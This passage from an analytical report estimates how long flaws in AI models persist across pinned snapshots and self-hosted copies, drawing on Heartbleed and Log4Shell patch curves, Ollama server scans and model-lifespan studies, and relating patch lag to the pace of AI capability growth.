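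| 30% alias, 30% pinned, 40% copies | 60% | 56% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Owners patch copies as fast as Heartbleed | 33% | 33% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Nobody ever fixes a copy | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The calculation assumes that a provider taking no special action shuts the model down on day 504. This figure comes from OpenAI's plan to shut down its GPT-5.1 snapshot of 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027, so a flaw found at release could last that long. The shortest notice OpenAI gives for preview models is about two weeks.

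The Heartbleed row starts from the slower of the two estimates for popular websites, 13% still vulnerable after two months. It then assumes that owners kept fixing 0.36% of the remaining servers a week, the rate Durumeric and colleagues found in late April 2014.

Until the shutdown, the result depends mostly on how many products have pinned the model. The shutdown date determines how long the result stays at that level but does not affect the four-year figure, which depends only on the number of copies and how quickly their owners replace them. The four-year figure is fifteen times higher if owners replace no copies than if they replace them at the Heartbleed pace.

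Assuming that every pinned customer waits for the shutdown is a little pessimistic. Kim estimates that 66% of migrations from OpenAI's models came after the models were shut down. If a third of pinned customers migrated early, about 31% of products would still have the flaw just before the shutdown, instead of 41%. Kim's data omit applications that never migrated, so the true figure is probably between the two.

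A much bigger assumption is that a repair exists on the first day. If the developer needs r days to make one and does nothing else in the meantime, S(t) stays at 100% until day r, and the curve starts then. With a 90-day delay, 100% of products would still be affected at day 90, instead of 43%. After a year the figure would be about 10%, almost the same as without the delay. A filter or a withdrawal could shorten the delay for people using a hosted model, but not for people who have their own copies.

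### A measured curve for self-hosted AI

Log4Shell is a stand-in for copies of AI models, but one measurement comes directly from AI servers. Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on a user's own machine, has no built-in password protection. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year, starting in February 2025, and recorded which version of Ollama each open server was running.

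For one flaw, the share of servers running a version older than the fix fell from 61% to 41% in two months. For another, it fell from 55% to 24% in seven months. These shares fell to 67% and 43% of their starting levels. The Weibull curve gives 69% and 55% at the same times.

The falling shares are weaker support for the curve than they seem, because upgrades explain little of the fall. Of the addresses that started below the fixed version, at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study, while between 30% and 65% were no longer visible. New addresses mostly ran newer versions. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against reading a falling share as evidence that owners are patching.

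An address may disappear because the owner switched the server off, put it behind a firewall or moved it to a new address. The typical address was visible on only five days, so many of these servers were probably experiments. A company's working product would probably stay online longer.

Vulnerable systems also kept appearing after the starting date. For each of the five flaws studied, between 882 and 1,796 addresses were first seen after that date running a version older than the fix. For a serious 2024 flaw nicknamed Probllama, the vulnerable share rose from 7.9% to 9.3% during the year. A survival curve leaves out these later arrivals because it follows only the systems affected at the start. The worked example therefore excludes everyone who builds a new product on an old, flawed copy.

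All five flaws were in Ollama's own software. Patches exist for them and need not change the model's answers. If owners rarely update existing installations even for fixes like these, there is little reason to expect them to replace flawed weights any faster.

### The nearest published estimates

No published study appears to estimate how long a known flaw survives across the products built on a model. Nguyen and colleagues found that 22.1% of the models a security scanner had flagged on Hugging Face were still named in at least one open-source project. They counted only once, so their figure can't show how quickly projects drop flagged models.

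*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) provides the most closely related estimate, of how long models stay popular with scientists. It followed 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. It defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak.

Lifespans fell by 23% with each later year of release. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. Whether a model's weights were open made no clear difference to its lifespan.

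If owners of copies behave like these scientists, the Log4Shell curve falls too slowly for recent models, because people will switch to better models before any repair arrives. But the study counts new papers each year, so it would miss a laboratory that published its results in 2024 and still runs the same model without publishing again. Trišović also had to leave out models whose use was still rising, which makes the measured lifespans somewhat too short.

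Data on requests to hosted models are similarly suggestive but incomplete. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found customers using old and new versions of the same open-weight models side by side, but it lacks the migration curves or survival analysis that it says would be needed to show inertia.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, tracks groups of users from month to month. Some early groups stayed with a model after newer models came out, while others soon left. Some people who had left DeepSeek's models came back a few months later. That would be like reinstalling a vulnerable version of software, and the worked example doesn't account for it.

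### Why the share of copies is not the share of harm

S(t) counts a product with a million users the same as a student's abandoned demonstration. Weighting by answers instead of products could correct this. Suppose downloaded copies produce 5% of the answers, pinned snapshots 60% and aliases 35%. The flawed share would then be 63% instead of 43% at day 90, but 2.4% instead of 9.5% after a year. These weights are as invented as the first set, though plausible, since providers advise business customers to pin snapshots.

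The most popular websites patched Heartbleed within two days, which is a reason to expect big services to be the first to fix a flawed model. The number of people exposed to Heartbleed probably fell much faster than the number of vulnerable servers. Some models are also used far more than others. Of the more than 5,000 code repositories in which Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models, 449 named the same one.

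Harm also depends on timing. The first recorded Heartbleed attack came less than a day after disclosure, so a server patched in the second week had already been exposed for much of the dangerous period. But a model that gives wrong drug doses can do harm without an attacker, in proportion to how often people ask it about drugs. One neglected product in a clinic could therefore do more harm than thousands of model files that nobody uses.

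For deliberate misuse, the share of copies hardly matters, because someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack needs to find only one copy that will still give it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that motivated people can still find versions that others have uploaded elsewhere. If S(t) for an open-weight model fell from 28% to 1%, the danger from a determined misuser might not change.

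### The lag compared with the pace of AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double about 2.5 times in Log4Shell's 308 days, and the newest models at the end of that period could handle tasks nearly six times as long as the newest models at the start could. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be less than three times as long.

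A flawed copy doesn't become more capable while it sits on a server, but its surroundings change, including the AI that attackers can use against it and the work that companies are willing to give it. A flaw that was a nuisance when a model only drafted emails could be serious once the model can send them.

This affects how soon it makes sense to act on a warning. Suppose researchers warn that a flaw is harmless now but will be dangerous once attackers have models that can handle tasks four times as long. Task length would have to double twice, which would take about eight months. In the worked example, if the provider announces the shutdown and publishes repaired weights immediately, 11% of products will still have the flaw when it becomes dangerous. If the provider waits four months to see whether the warning was right, 42% will.

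Nearly all of the difference comes from pinned customers, whose snapshot would still be about two months from retirement. For copies, waiting raises the affected share only from 53% to 62%, because most owners who respond at all do so in the first weeks. So an early start helps most where the provider controls the date. A provider that waits can make up for some of the delay by giving shorter notice, but this breaks more products.

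This argument may not apply, for several reasons. Task length does not measure harm, and many flaws, such as wrong drug doses, are already as dangerous as they will ever be. The trend may also flatten, which Anthropic accepts is possible but thinks unlikely. Anthropic's newest model was already near the limit of what the standard test could measure. Faster progress gives people a reason to abandon old models sooner, as scientists seem to have done.

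AI could also speed up fixes, but the evidence from software is mixed. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in security research, examined 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to software companies and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. The median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team took 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general in 2026.

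Anthropic says that patching has become the bottleneck in cyber defence, now that AI can find flaws so quickly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found no slowdown in patching among published flaws. The number disclosed doubled, but software companies and Linux distributors fixed them about as quickly as before. That study could count only flaws already fixed and disclosed, so it would have missed a growing backlog of unpublished ones. Both studies also stop at the release or distribution of a fix, and most of the 308 days came after that.
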